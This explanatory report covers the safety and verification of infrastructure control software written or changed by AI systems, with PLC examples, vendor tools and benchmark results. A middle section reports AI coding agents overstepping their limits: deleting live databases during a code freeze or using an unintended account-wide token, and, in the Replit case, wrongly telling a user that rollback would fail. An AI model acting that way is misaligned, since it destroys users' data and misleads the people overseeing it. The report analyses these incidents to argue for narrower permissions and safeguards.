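# Safety and verification of infrastructure control software written or changed by AI systems

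## What is control software, and how is it normally changed safely?

Control software reads sensors and commands physical equipment. It runs in relays that disconnect faulty power lines, inverters that connect solar panels to the grid, computers that manage a car's brakes, and controllers that heat and ventilate buildings. A mistake in the code can open a valve or trip a breaker. For decades engineers wrote control software by hand, or with tools that followed fixed translation rules. AI systems now write and edit some of it. How far operators can rely on AI-written control code depends partly on the safeguards engineers had already built around handwritten code.

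### The devices and their two layers of software

Most of these devices are part of a control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. In the loop, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The loop repeats within milliseconds for a fast process and within minutes for a slow one.

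On the grid, a protection relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a short circuit or another fault. It must act too quickly to wait for instructions from a control room, and NIST notes that such devices mostly have local programming that lets them act on their own. An inverter turns direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current, and its software sets how the unit responds when grid voltage or frequency drifts. A car's brake computer compares wheel speeds and reduces brake pressure on a wheel that is about to lock, while a drive computer sets the motor's torque. Building controllers respond more slowly. When temperature or humidity leaves its set range, the controller signals a box in the air duct to adjust the airflow.

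Firmware is the built-in software of such a device. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry guide to the main international standard on functional safety, defines it as software that the manufacturer supplies and the end user cannot modify. The application program runs on top of the firmware and is specific to the site. The division is clearest in a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a control program in a repeating cycle. The manufacturer sells a general-purpose machine, and an engineer at the plant writes the rules for it, such as closing a particular valve at a given level. These programs are usually written in languages from the standard IEC 61131-3, which include graphical ones like ladder diagrams, which resemble relay wiring, and Structured Text, which looks rather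 like C. By contrast, users of a smart pressure transmitter can change only a few settings, such as the measuring range and the alarm level.

In a certified safety PLC, at most 1% of failures are both dangerous and undetected, because internal checks cover the hardware, the operating system and the firmware, according to *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards* (Germinario, Fernández and Blanco, 2023), written at the physics laboratory CERN. Those checks do not cover the user's application program, so a certified controller will run a wrong program exactly as written. Faulty firmware can affect more controllers than a faulty application program, because a manufacturer may send one update to every unit of a model.

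### One scan, and a tank that must not overflow

One cycle of a PLC is a scan. Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues, in *Automating Test Generation of Industrial Control Software through a PLC-to-Python Translation Framework*, divide it into three stages:

1. The controller reads its inputs. The program typically works from this stored copy, so a change in the plant a moment later stays invisible until the next scan.
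2. The controller runs the program and calculates new values for the outputs and for internal variables such as timers and counters.
3. The controller writes the outputs, and the actuators receive their commands.

The loop also includes diagnostics and communication. Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues give a typical scan time of between 10 microseconds and 10 milliseconds.

A simple tank shows what the cycle means for the person writing the code. The tank overflows at 200 cm. With the inlet valve open, the level rises 2 cm per second. The valve takes 3 seconds to close, and a cautious engineer assumes full flow until it has shut. A scan lasts 0.1 second, slower than the typical range but easy to calculate with, and the controller does its work in a brief burst at the start of each scan. In the worst case the level passes the closing threshold just after a reading, and the program misses it for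 one whole scan. After the moment when the program should order closure, the level can therefore still rise by

2 cm/s × (0.1 s + 3 s) = 6.2 cm.

The program has to order closure below 193.8 cm. A program that orders it at 195 cm may have no coding errors, but the tank will still overflow. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major accident hazards, includes speed of response and adequate margins among the conditions for safe performance.

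Now suppose the engineers choose 190 cm for closing and 150 cm for reopening, so that the valve does not flutter around a single threshold. In Structured Text:

```
IF level >= 190 THEN
    open_valve := FALSE;
ELSIF level <= 150 THEN
    open_valve := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

At 170 cm neither branch runs, and `open_valve` keeps its value from the previous scan, so the valve is open if the tank is filling and closed if it is draining. A tester who enters 170 without also setting up this history learns little from the output. When the controller restarts, the level alone doesn't determine whether the valve should be open, so someone has to specify the starting value.

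Timers also add delay. An on-delay timer, called TON in the IEC languages, passes a signal on only after it has lasted for a set time. An engineer might add a two-second delay to stop ripples on the surface from closing the valve. The level would then rise another 4 cm, taking the worst-case peak from 196.2 cm to 200.2 cm, just over the rim, even though the edit is tiny and looks like an improvement.

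Like much ordinary software, control software keeps state and has deadlines, but the plant keeps moving while the program runs, and operators often cannot use the usual remedies. NIST notes that restarting a component is often unacceptable in operational technology, that outages must be planned days or weeks ahead, and that equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years.

### How engineers change it

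The conventional process gives several people, at several points, a chance to notice those 4 cm. It begins with a written change request and a hazard analysis, which covers what the equipment could do if the change goes wrong and how bad that would be. Under the 61508 Association's guide, the impact analysis comes before anyone implements the change. For the timer, that means checking what else depends on how quickly the valve closes.

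The next step is to write the specification, which states what the software must and must not do. The 61508 Association asks for requirements that are precise, unambiguous and testable, and that cover start-up, shutdown, maintenance and foreseeable abnormal conditions as well as normal running. "Filter out ripples" does not meet these criteria. "Close the valve in time to keep the level below 198 cm at the highest inlet flow" comes much closer, and it would have exposed the two-second delay at once.

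An engineer then writes the code and someone else reviews it. The reviewer should be more independent when the danger is greater. The guide recommends an independent person at the lowest integrity level and an independent organisation at the highest. At the levels in between, a novel design, greater complexity or a larger change to the requirements are reasons to choose a more independent reviewer.

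Engineers then test the change, away from the plant first where possible. NIST says both the vendor and the end user should test updates thoroughly, and that the system may need revalidation. During commissioning, engineers install the program on the real equipment and test it there. They also check that the new version arrived intact and fully replaced the old one. The change record includes the reason for the change, its details and its approval, and the site must be able to rebuild earlier versions. Inspectors at major-hazard sites look for such records. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* lists risk assessments, safety and software requirement specifications, and reports on testing, installation, commissioning and validation.

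Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified behaviour is what the plant and its users need. If the tank's specification requires the program to order closure at 195 cm and the program does exactly that, it passes verification even though the tank overflows. Only validation can catch this error, because the error is in the specification itself.

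FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* breaks down 34 control system incidents, analysed by HSE, by primary cause. Inadequate specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 20%, design and implementation (which includes coding) for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. The sample is too small to give precise shares, and the data are old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeated the analysis unchanged from 1995, though HSE maintains that the lessons still apply. If the pattern holds even roughly, an AI system that wrote perfect code from a poor specification would not address the most common cause of these incidents. Many AI edits to software in existing plants would also be changes after commissioning, the second most common cause.

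### Safety functions and integrity levels

In addition to the change process, engineers rely on safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, when a hazard arises. For the tank, this could be a separate level switch that closes a separate shut-off valve. If the main controller freezes with the inlet open just as the level passes 190 cm, the tank overflows 5 seconds later. The 61508 Association calls this interval the process safety time. A shut-off valve as slow as the ordinary one would use 3 of the 5 seconds available to prevent an overflow.

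The second system helps only if it does not fail along with the first. A common-cause failure is one in which two or more safeguards fail for the same reason. HSE therefore asks for protection that is sufficiently independent of ordinary control, and it is also concerned about shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff. In 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, an English fuel depot. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* lists Buncefield among the major accidents in which failure to control process conditions or electrical risks was a main or underlying cause.

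HSE also bars a site from claiming that its ordinary controller has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. The risk assessment has to treat a controller failure as part of how an accident starts, and can't count the controller as a barrier against that accident. The safety case therefore already allows for occasional failures in ordinary control code, but only at a certain rate. A run of bad AI edits would trigger the safety function more often than its designers assumed.

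The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for better rates than that. Germinario and colleagues give the following bands, and the column of years is converted from their figures.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous operation) | Equivalent to one failure in | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
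| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The hourly rates apply to functions that work continuously or act more than once a year. The last column applies to functions that act less often, as an overflow trip should.

These numbers suit hardware better than software. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia separates random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic faults, which come from errors in specification and design and appear under particular combinations of inputs or conditions. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. The two-second timer is wrong from its first scan, but the error has no effect until the level reaches 190 cm at full flow. Adding a second controller with the same program does not help,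 because both will wait the same two seconds. *Control systems* describes identical processors that monitor each other as "extremely vulnerable" to failing together. HSE therefore prescribes redundancy, fault detection and periodic testing against random failures, and a managed lifecycle and diverse technology against systematic ones.

Engineers also cannot practically establish a program's SIL by counting failures. Demonstrating even the bottom of SIL 1 would take more than a decade of running without a dangerous failure, and any edit would mean starting again. For software, the SIL therefore specifies how rigorous the engineering methods must be. In the scale that the 61508 Association quotes from the standard, SIL 1 and 2 call for at least techniques with limited objective criteria, such as testing based on judgement. SIL 3 calls for objective criteria where they are available, such as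 tests with measured coverage. SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available, which can mean formal proof. Engineers must still judge whether a good method will produce a low failure rate, and they have based that judgement on experience with human developers and conventional tools.

### What AI authorship changes

Machine-written control code is not new. Germinario and colleagues built a tool that uses one-to-one rules to turn a table of causes and effects into a ladder program, and also produces formal properties and test cases for checking the result. They tried it on a safety system for a magnet test bench at CERN, with more than 350 variables in 19 tables. Engineers can examine fixed translation rules like these once and reuse them. A language model has no such rules for turning a plain-English request into code, so one good program is weak evidence that the next will be good.

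The most visible effect of AI is that changes are written faster and in greater numbers. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools, can edit a program, run tests and start again within minutes. The rest of the process is still limited by planned outages and human attention. Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues report that testing in the programming environments for PLCs is still mostly manual, slow and error-prone. Writing changes faster doesn't speed up this testing, and a longer queue of changes makes it tempting to check each one less.

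It is harder to measure how well people understand the code. An engineer who writes the timer by hand usually knows why it is there and may remember it when the site installs a bigger inlet pump. If an AI writes the timer, there might never be anyone at the site who knows why it is there, and the code may stay in service for 10 years or more. The model can give an explanation on request, but someone still has to know enough about the tank to check it.

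The standard also grades a checker's independence by whether they are a separate person, department or organisation, and HSE wants competent persons to design and carry out modifications. Neither clearly covers a second copy of the model that wrote the code. The copy can review the code in a fresh session with no memory of the first session, but it still shares the training that led the original to overlook the 4 cm.

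## What control software do AI systems already write, and what may they deploy?

Several large makers of industrial controllers now sell AI assistants that write PLC programs. Most of the public evidence comes from the sellers. It shows fairly well what the assistants can do inside an engineer's software, but little about how much of their code now runs real equipment. In ABB's research, which is the most detailed, an engineer performs the final step of loading the program into a working controller.

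### Assistants inside the engineering software

Engineers usually write PLC programs in software that also stores the list of devices and links each sensor signal to a variable. An engineer who used an ordinary chatbot had to describe these devices and variables to it, then copy its answer back by hand. Newer tools work directly on the project. CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, a white paper from a maker of PLC programming software, describes a connection that lets language models read a project and generate code for it.

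Siemens (2026) put its Eigen Engineering Agent on general sale in April 2026. The agent writes code, configures devices and builds operator screens in TIA Portal, the company's engineering software. According to Siemens, it splits a task into steps, carries them out, checks the result against the project's requirements and repeats the work until the result is ready for an engineer to review. Siemens has since enabled the agent to add devices from electrical design files to a project and to turn a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project. If an engineer described the overflowing tank but left out the valve's three-second closing time, the agent would have to ask for it or guess.

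More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot. Siemens claims that the agent works two to five times faster than manual methods, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality", but doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured quality or how often engineers rejected the output. Prism Systems, an American firm, says it used the agent to create, modify and import PLC code, and ANDRITZ Metals says it used the agent to write and document code. All About Industries reported a plan to use an earlier Siemens assistant at thyssenkrupp sites worldwide from 2025.

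Schneider Electric (2026) makes similar claims for the copilot it built with Microsoft. Engineering teams report saving up to half their time on control configuration and documentation, and some production line changes now take hours instead of weeks. The company also describes a green hydrogen plant in India that has run autonomously for more than 6,000 hours (about eight months), but it doesn't say that AI wrote the plant's control code. Even if it had, the run would be too short to show that the code meets the bottom of SIL 1, which corresponds to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

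Vendors differ in how they limit their tools. Rockwell Automation's help page *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot* describes an assistant that can, at an engineer's request, write a new program, assign it to a controller and schedule it to run. The Copilot can explain safety-related code but can't modify it. The page also warns engineers to send an update command after they edit a project by hand, because the Copilot otherwise works from an outdated version of the project and may give wrong answers. According to Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering*, engineers review and approve every result before it goes into the project, so this safeguard depends on how carefully they review.

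### ABB's Spec2Control

ABB, which sells control systems for power plants, refineries and other large sites, has published a much fuller account of its own tool. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the control narrative, a document in which a contractor explains in prose how a plant should behave. These documents run from 5 pages to more than 500. A narrative might require that acid flow into a reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full.

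A language model typically works through the narrative one section at a time. It first identifies the control strategy, such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio. It then picks ready-made function blocks from a library, connects them, and sets their parameters and alarm levels. Conventional code turns the result into a diagram that an engineer can open, correct, test and deploy. Because the model mostly assembles blocks that ABB has already tested, it can make fewer kinds of mistakes than a model that writes everything from scratch, but it can still connect a block wrongly or give it a wrong value.

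Customers' narratives are confidential, so the researchers used a language model to write ten new ones, based on textbooks and plant diagrams, and had control engineers check them. ABB's experts also reviewed a reference diagram for each of the 65 sections. Against these references, GPT-5 correctly identified every control strategy and 98.6% of their connections. It also got 168 of 173 alarm settings right. In the other five, it either invented a value or missed one that the narrative specified, an error that could keep the tank's high-level alarm from sounding.

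The connection score covers only a small part of each diagram, about three connections per section on average. In the diagram for the feed system of a distillation plant, it covers 2 of 21 connections. The researchers left out what they call "glue logic", meaning the timers, arithmetic and true-or-false conditions that join the main blocks. Engineers can build this logic correctly in many ways, so comparing it with one reference diagram would be of little use. That is a fair reason, but it means the score would not cover the two-second timer that overflowed the tank. The small test library also lacked good blocks for some safety features, such as permitted operating ranges. For these features, the model sometimes devised its own logic and sometimes left the feature out.

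The researchers also did not run the diagrams against simulated sensors and actuators. They argue that industrial practice already requires simulation and acceptance tests before deployment, and that their tool fits into this process. This argument is reasonable, but it means the safety of the result depends on checks the study did not carry out.

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the tool saves 94% to 96% of human labour. They allow 5 minutes to fix errors in a generated diagram, compared with 85.6 to 128.4 minutes to draw one by hand. They did not time engineers at the task, but assumed that drawing a diagram takes two to three times as long as reviewing one. They leave out review time, which they estimate at a median of 42.8 minutes, because a diagram needs review whoever drew it. If review is counted in both cases, the work per section falls from between 128 and 171 minutes to about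 48, a saving of 63% to 72%. Review then makes up about nine-tenths of the remaining human time.

ABB has also tried the tool on customer projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt production facility. For self-contained sections that used a single strategy and had no sequences of steps, the output was as good as in the main test. Start-up and shutdown sequences were left for future work, and the function that merges new logic with a plant's existing logic was still under development. The study therefore provides evidence about writing control logic for new plants but little about editing it in existing ones, and changes after commissioning were the second most common cause of incidents in HSE's analysis.

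### Grids, vehicles and buildings

There is much less evidence from outside factories and process plants. CASMT, a Chinese company that builds production lines for electric vehicle parts, used the Siemens agent on a line for electromechanical brakes. However, the code runs the machines that make the brakes and does not run in the car. One of ABB's customer projects was at an offshore converter station, but it concerned the station's water supply. None of these vendors describes AI-written code running in a protection relay, an inverter, a car's brake computer or a building's heating controller.

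The broadest figure for devices of this kind comes from a RunSafe Security (2025) survey of more than 200 people in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems (computers built into equipment) in critical infrastructure. Of these, 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production. The company says such code already runs in medical devices, industrial control systems, vehicles and energy infrastructure, but it does not list buildings.

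The 83% is the share of respondents who had deployed AI-generated code, so someone who once shipped an AI-written logging routine counts the same as someone whose brake controller is mostly AI-written. According to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, which covered the survey in January 2026, the figure includes people who had deployed such code only "in limited cases". Testing and validation were the most common use of AI, at 28%, ahead of code generation at 19%. Fewer respondents said they currently use AI tools in embedded development (80.5%) than had deployed AI-generated code. Former users or code from suppliers could explain the gap, but so could loosely worded questions.

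RunSafe also sells software that protects embedded devices while they run, so it gains if readers conclude that AI-generated code is widespread and needs this protection. The survey is decent evidence that many embedded developers have used AI for some production code, but it can't show how much of that code controls physical equipment or how critical the equipment is.

### A ladder of authority

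An AI system that only suggests code poses a different risk from one that can load that code into a running controller. The table sorts the documented products and trials into five levels, from the least authority given to the AI system to the most.

| What the AI system may do | Documented product or trial |
|---|---|
| Suggest code | Beckhoff's TwinCAT CoAgent; Schneider Electric's Industrial Copilot |
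| Edit a project | ABB's Spec2Control, for new diagrams; Rockwell Automation's Copilot, except for safety code; language models connected through CODESYS |
| Run tests | Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent; Rockwell Automation's simulated factory; agents from Schneider Electric and Microsoft |
| Load a test controller | None of these vendors describes it |
| Change live equipment | Beckhoff's voice-controlled robot, at a trade fair |

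Rockwell's Copilot can allocate a program to a controller. This appears to change only the project and not to deploy the program, because none of the prompts that Rockwell lists is for loading a program into the hardware.

On the third rung, the vendors mean different things by testing. Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration in which AI agents help build a controller project and check it against a digital twin, a simulated copy of the factory, before anyone installs equipment. Siemens says its agent validates all its outputs, but doesn't say whether that includes simulating the machine. Schneider Electric says only that agents "validate logic before deployment", and describes the wider workflow as still in development with Microsoft. A buyer would need to ask whether a vendor checks only that a program compiles or also runs it on a simulated machine, for example to fill and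 drain a tank, because these are very different tests.

At the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, Beckhoff planned to show an industrial robot that takes spoken commands. IEN Europe's *Taking Automation to the Next Level With Natural Language* describes an AI agent that translates speech into machine commands and directs the planning of the robot's path. Industry EMEA reports that in an earlier demonstration with floating transport platforms, the controller converted the spoken request into predictable movements and kept to its normal timing. The AI could change what live equipment did next, while conventional software still governed the motion. An agent that could replace the controller's program would have more power, because it could also alter the rules that keep the motion within bounds.

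An AI system's actual place on the ladder depends on its permissions, which can be wider than anyone intended. The clearest examples so far come from ordinary IT.

### When AI agents could change live IT systems

Replit sells a coding platform with an AI agent that builds and edits software. In July 2025 the agent deleted the data in a user's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. The user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had declared the freeze. The agent was working in development but had access to the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work. He recovered the data anyway, and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

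Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction that nothing in the system enforced.

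Amazon disputes the press account of an interruption at its cloud business in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, which was based on four people familiar with the matter, the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool.

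Amazon blames "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access rights, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says that no customer contacted it about the event and that the second outage never happened. Amazon doesn't explain how it restored the service. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

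The two accounts of the December event differ less than they seem to, because Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change. Amazon argues that the permissions were at fault, which is right in a narrow sense, since a tool without those permissions could not have deleted the environment. But a person with the same permissions might have stopped before taking such a drastic step. Narrow permissions are valuable because safety then no longer depends on whether the person or tool stops.

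The best-documented case of 2026 happened on 24 April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find the records of people who had come to collect a car.

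Railway's account comes from Abdelwahab's post on the company blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a stored digital key, on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the whole account. Users who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. The backups had only disappeared from view, though PocketOS's founder believed they were gone too, and Railway restored the data. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both the dashboard and the older interface.

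Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection that gives agents a fixed set of tools, and claims this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent limited to permitted actions can still take one at the wrong moment.

### From databases to physical equipment

Plants have almost the same permission problem. Railway's system accepted the delete command because the token was valid, and a PLC will likewise run a wrong program exactly as written. A plant engineer's computer may hold both the project files and a working connection to the controllers. An agent with permission only to edit the project could still find a way to load it onto a controller, much as the PocketOS agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use. The remedies from IT also make sense here. An agent that works on a test controller should have no route to the live one, and its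 access rights should cover only its current task.

Restoring from a copy works less well in a plant. Replit's user and PocketOS got their data back because copies existed. A plant can also restore the previous version of a program, but that won't return spilled petrol to a tank or repair a motor that ran too fast. There is also less time to notice a mistake. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the tank from the earlier example overflows five seconds after its controller freezes at 190 cm. A 48-hour delay like Railway's could work for installing a new program, since the old one keeps running in the meantime. Once the new program is in control, its commands can't be delayed like this, because a command to close a valve has to take effect at once.

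The faults may also be harder to detect. All three IT incidents began with a deletion, which people noticed because something they needed was missing, whereas the tank's two-second timer could go unnoticed for months.

In one respect, a plant can be better protected than these IT systems were. The tank's separate level switch and shut-off valve will prevent an overflow no matter who wrote the main program, as long as the agent can't also change the switch's settings. Rockwell's ban on AI edits to safety code helps preserve that separation. A general-purpose agent with broad access to an engineer's computer may have no such limit.

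None of the three IT incidents damaged physical equipment, and neither Koziolek and colleagues nor the other vendors report an accident caused by AI-written control code. In the RunSafe survey, a third of organisations had suffered a cyber incident involving embedded software in the past year, but Help Net Security notes that the survey did not attribute these directly to AI. The lack of reported accidents is only weak evidence that the code is safe, because vendors rarely publicise failures in their customers' plants and the survey covered cyber incidents, which would not include a tank that overflowed because of a badly chosen timer. Even after an accident, investigators might struggle to link the faulty code to an AI system unless the site's change record named the tool that wrote it.

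## How often is AI-written control code wrong, and in what ways?

The best evidence of how often AI-written control code fails comes from benchmarks, because accident records can't yet show it. In these benchmarks, researchers give language models programming tasks and run the resulting code. Two large ones appeared in October 2026. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked for a small PLC program got it right about three times in four. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to simulated machines. The model with the best overall score succeeded in 84% of easy cases, but in only a quarter of cases where separate jobs shared equipment.

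### Programs that compile and still misbehave

A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Some studies rely heavily on whether code compiles because this is easy to measure. *AutoPLC*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues, describes a tool that looks up a vendor's functions and similar past programs, writes the code, and corrects it up to three times using the compiler's error messages. More than 90% of its programs compiled across 914 tasks in the Siemens and CODESYS versions of Structured Text. When the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was used on its own, between 15% and 58% compiled, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers then ran test cases on 71 of the tool's programs that compiled, and only 35 passed every test.

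Chen and colleagues' benchmark, CycleBench, measures this gap on a larger scale. The researchers built its 301 Structured Text tasks from existing programs, many of them from public code collections. Each task gives the model a written requirement and a list of inputs and outputs. A reference program, hidden from the model during the task, defines the correct behaviour. The researchers ran the model's program and the reference program with the same inputs, starting values and simulated clock, compared every output after every scan, and counted any mismatch as a failure.

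They tried eight models with four methods each. One method was direct generation, in which the model writes the program in one go. The other three were versions of earlier research tools, including AutoPLC, that add steps such as planning and repair. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. Direct generation produced correct programs slightly more often than average, at 74.63%, but its results depended strongly on program length.

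| Length of the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Wrong, as a share of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 lines | 90.83% | 87.17% | 4% |
| 21 to 40 lines | 88.62% | 80.43% | 9% |
| 41 to 80 lines | 72.92% | 54.63% | 25% |
| More than 80 lines | 72.69% | 48.61% | 33% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, matters most to a plant because the compiler automatically stops the remaining failures. The figures for the longest group are rough because it contains only 27 tasks. The longest reference program has just 170 lines, and the software for a real site can be far longer.

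Better models fail less often mainly because they make fewer of the mistakes that a compiler catches. With direct generation, 96.68% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled and 84.39% worked. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the weakest of the eight models, the figures were 69.10% and 58.47%. The share of programs that compiled but didn't work was about the same for both, at 12.29% and 10.63%. An engineer who relied on the compiler to find faulty programs would therefore miss nearly four-fifths of GPT-5.5's failures, compared with about a quarter of Qwen3-Coder-Next's.

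The same gap exists outside industrial control. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 specialised languages, including Structured Text. On average, 31% of the outputs passed a syntax check and 12% did what the task required. Most of the models were small and open, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current commercial products perform.

Code tends to score higher in studies where people or models only read it. Yang and colleagues asked five experts to rate a sample of programs that had compiled, and correctness averaged 4.18 out of 5. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* reports near-perfect scores for Structured Text, based on similarity to existing code, ratings by a language model and expert review. It leaves runtime tests for future work. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose,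 but a wrong statement order or a missing scan is easy to overlook when reading code.

### Errors that last only a few scans

One failure in CycleBench involves a shift register, a row of stored bits. At each clock signal, every bit moves one place along and a new bit enters at the front. Engineers can use one to track items on a conveyor, with a 1 for each position that holds an item. The register in this task has four bits, Q0 to Q3, and takes each new bit from an input called D0. A "set" signal turns all four bits to 1, and a "reset" signal turns them to 0.

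A correct program moves the far end first:

```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o wrote the assignments in the opposite order, starting with `Q0 := D0`. Structured Text runs statements one after another, so the next statement copied the value just written instead of the old one. The new bit therefore reached every position in the register in a single scan.

| Scan | Event | Correct Q0–Q3 | GPT-4o's program |
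|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift, with D0 = 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

On a conveyor, this program would lose track of three items at scan 12. The reset at scan 14 then hides the mistake, and the program finishes with the right outputs. A tester who looks at scan 10 and next at scan 15 sees nothing wrong.

Chen and colleagues measured how often checking only some scans misses a failure. They examined 157 failures by five models in which a directly generated program ran to the end but gave a wrong output somewhere. Checking the first and last scans plus every second scan missed 11 of the failures. Checking every fifth scan instead missed 34, and every tenth missed 47. Checking only the last scan missed 98. In 144 of the 157 failures, the outputs later matched the reference again, and in 115, no run of wrong outputs lasted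 longer than five scans.

Periodic checks can miss an error that starts and ends between two of them, so the result also depends on which scan the tester checks first. Checking every fifth scan misses the two-scan error in the shift register for three of the five possible starting scans. Across all 157 failures, checking at that interval missed between 19 and 44, depending on the starting scan.

How much a brief error matters depends on the equipment. In another task, a program turned on a light one scan late after a motion sensor triggered, which nobody would notice if a scan took 10 milliseconds. A valve that takes 3 seconds to close will barely respond to a wrong command that lasts two such scans. But a counter keeps its wrong total, and a breaker that trips on one wrong output may stay open until someone resets it. CycleBench counts all of these as failures, so its failure rate includes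 some faults that would be harmless in practice. It also misses faults that appear only after a longer run or a rarer sequence of inputs, because the typical task ran for only 15 scans in one scenario. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

### Programs connected to a simulated machine

In a plant, a wrong command changes later sensor readings. CycleBench does not capture this effect because it gives each program a fixed list of inputs. PLCWorld reproduces it with three updates in every scan. First, the program uses the current sensor readings and its stored values to produce new stored values and a set of commands. The simulator then calculates the plant's next state from its current state, those commands, outside conditions such as a new job request, and the length of the scan. Finally, it derives new sensor readings from that state for the program to use in the next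 scan.

Kim and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a program that tells a gripper to close on a part, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. In one of their tasks, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close. A program that waited 0.15 seconds would lift the part when the gripper was quick and leave it behind when the gripper was slow, even though the commands came in the right order both times. A sound program waits until a sensor confirms the grip. To catch programs that work only when the equipment moves at certain speeds, the researchers ran each one under several permitted conditions, 473 in all for 100 tasks.

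The tasks are synthetic but follow patterns the researchers found in 2,201 industrial project files and engineering documents. Half involve device movement and half involve material handling. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks involve several functions of one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment or space, such as a rotating table used for assembly, inspection, rework and removal. Four practitioners reviewed all the task descriptions. The researchers' reference programs completed all 473 cases without breaking a safety rule, so the tasks are solvable.

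Six models wrote three programs for each task, each in a single attempt without tools or feedback. The rates below are calculated from Kim and colleagues' results and combine both halves of the benchmark. The last column covers only the programs that ran.

| Model | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 84% | 25% | 17% |
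| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 83% | 14% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 69% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 51% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 1% | 0% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 scored 83.96% on easy cases and 24.51% on hard ones. It did just as well on medium cases as on easy ones, which suggests that it could coordinate the steps of a single job but struggled when several jobs competed for the same equipment. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the hard tasks are also much bigger, and size alone might account for part of the drop. The hard movement tasks average 128 inputs and outputs, compared with 9 for the easy ones.

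GPT-4o's success rate differed widely between benchmarks. It passed 73% of the CycleBench tasks with direct generation but succeeded in 2% of the PLCWorld cases. Most of its PLCWorld programs failed an initial check of their format, inputs and outputs. Even among the 219 cases that ran, only 31 (14%) succeeded.

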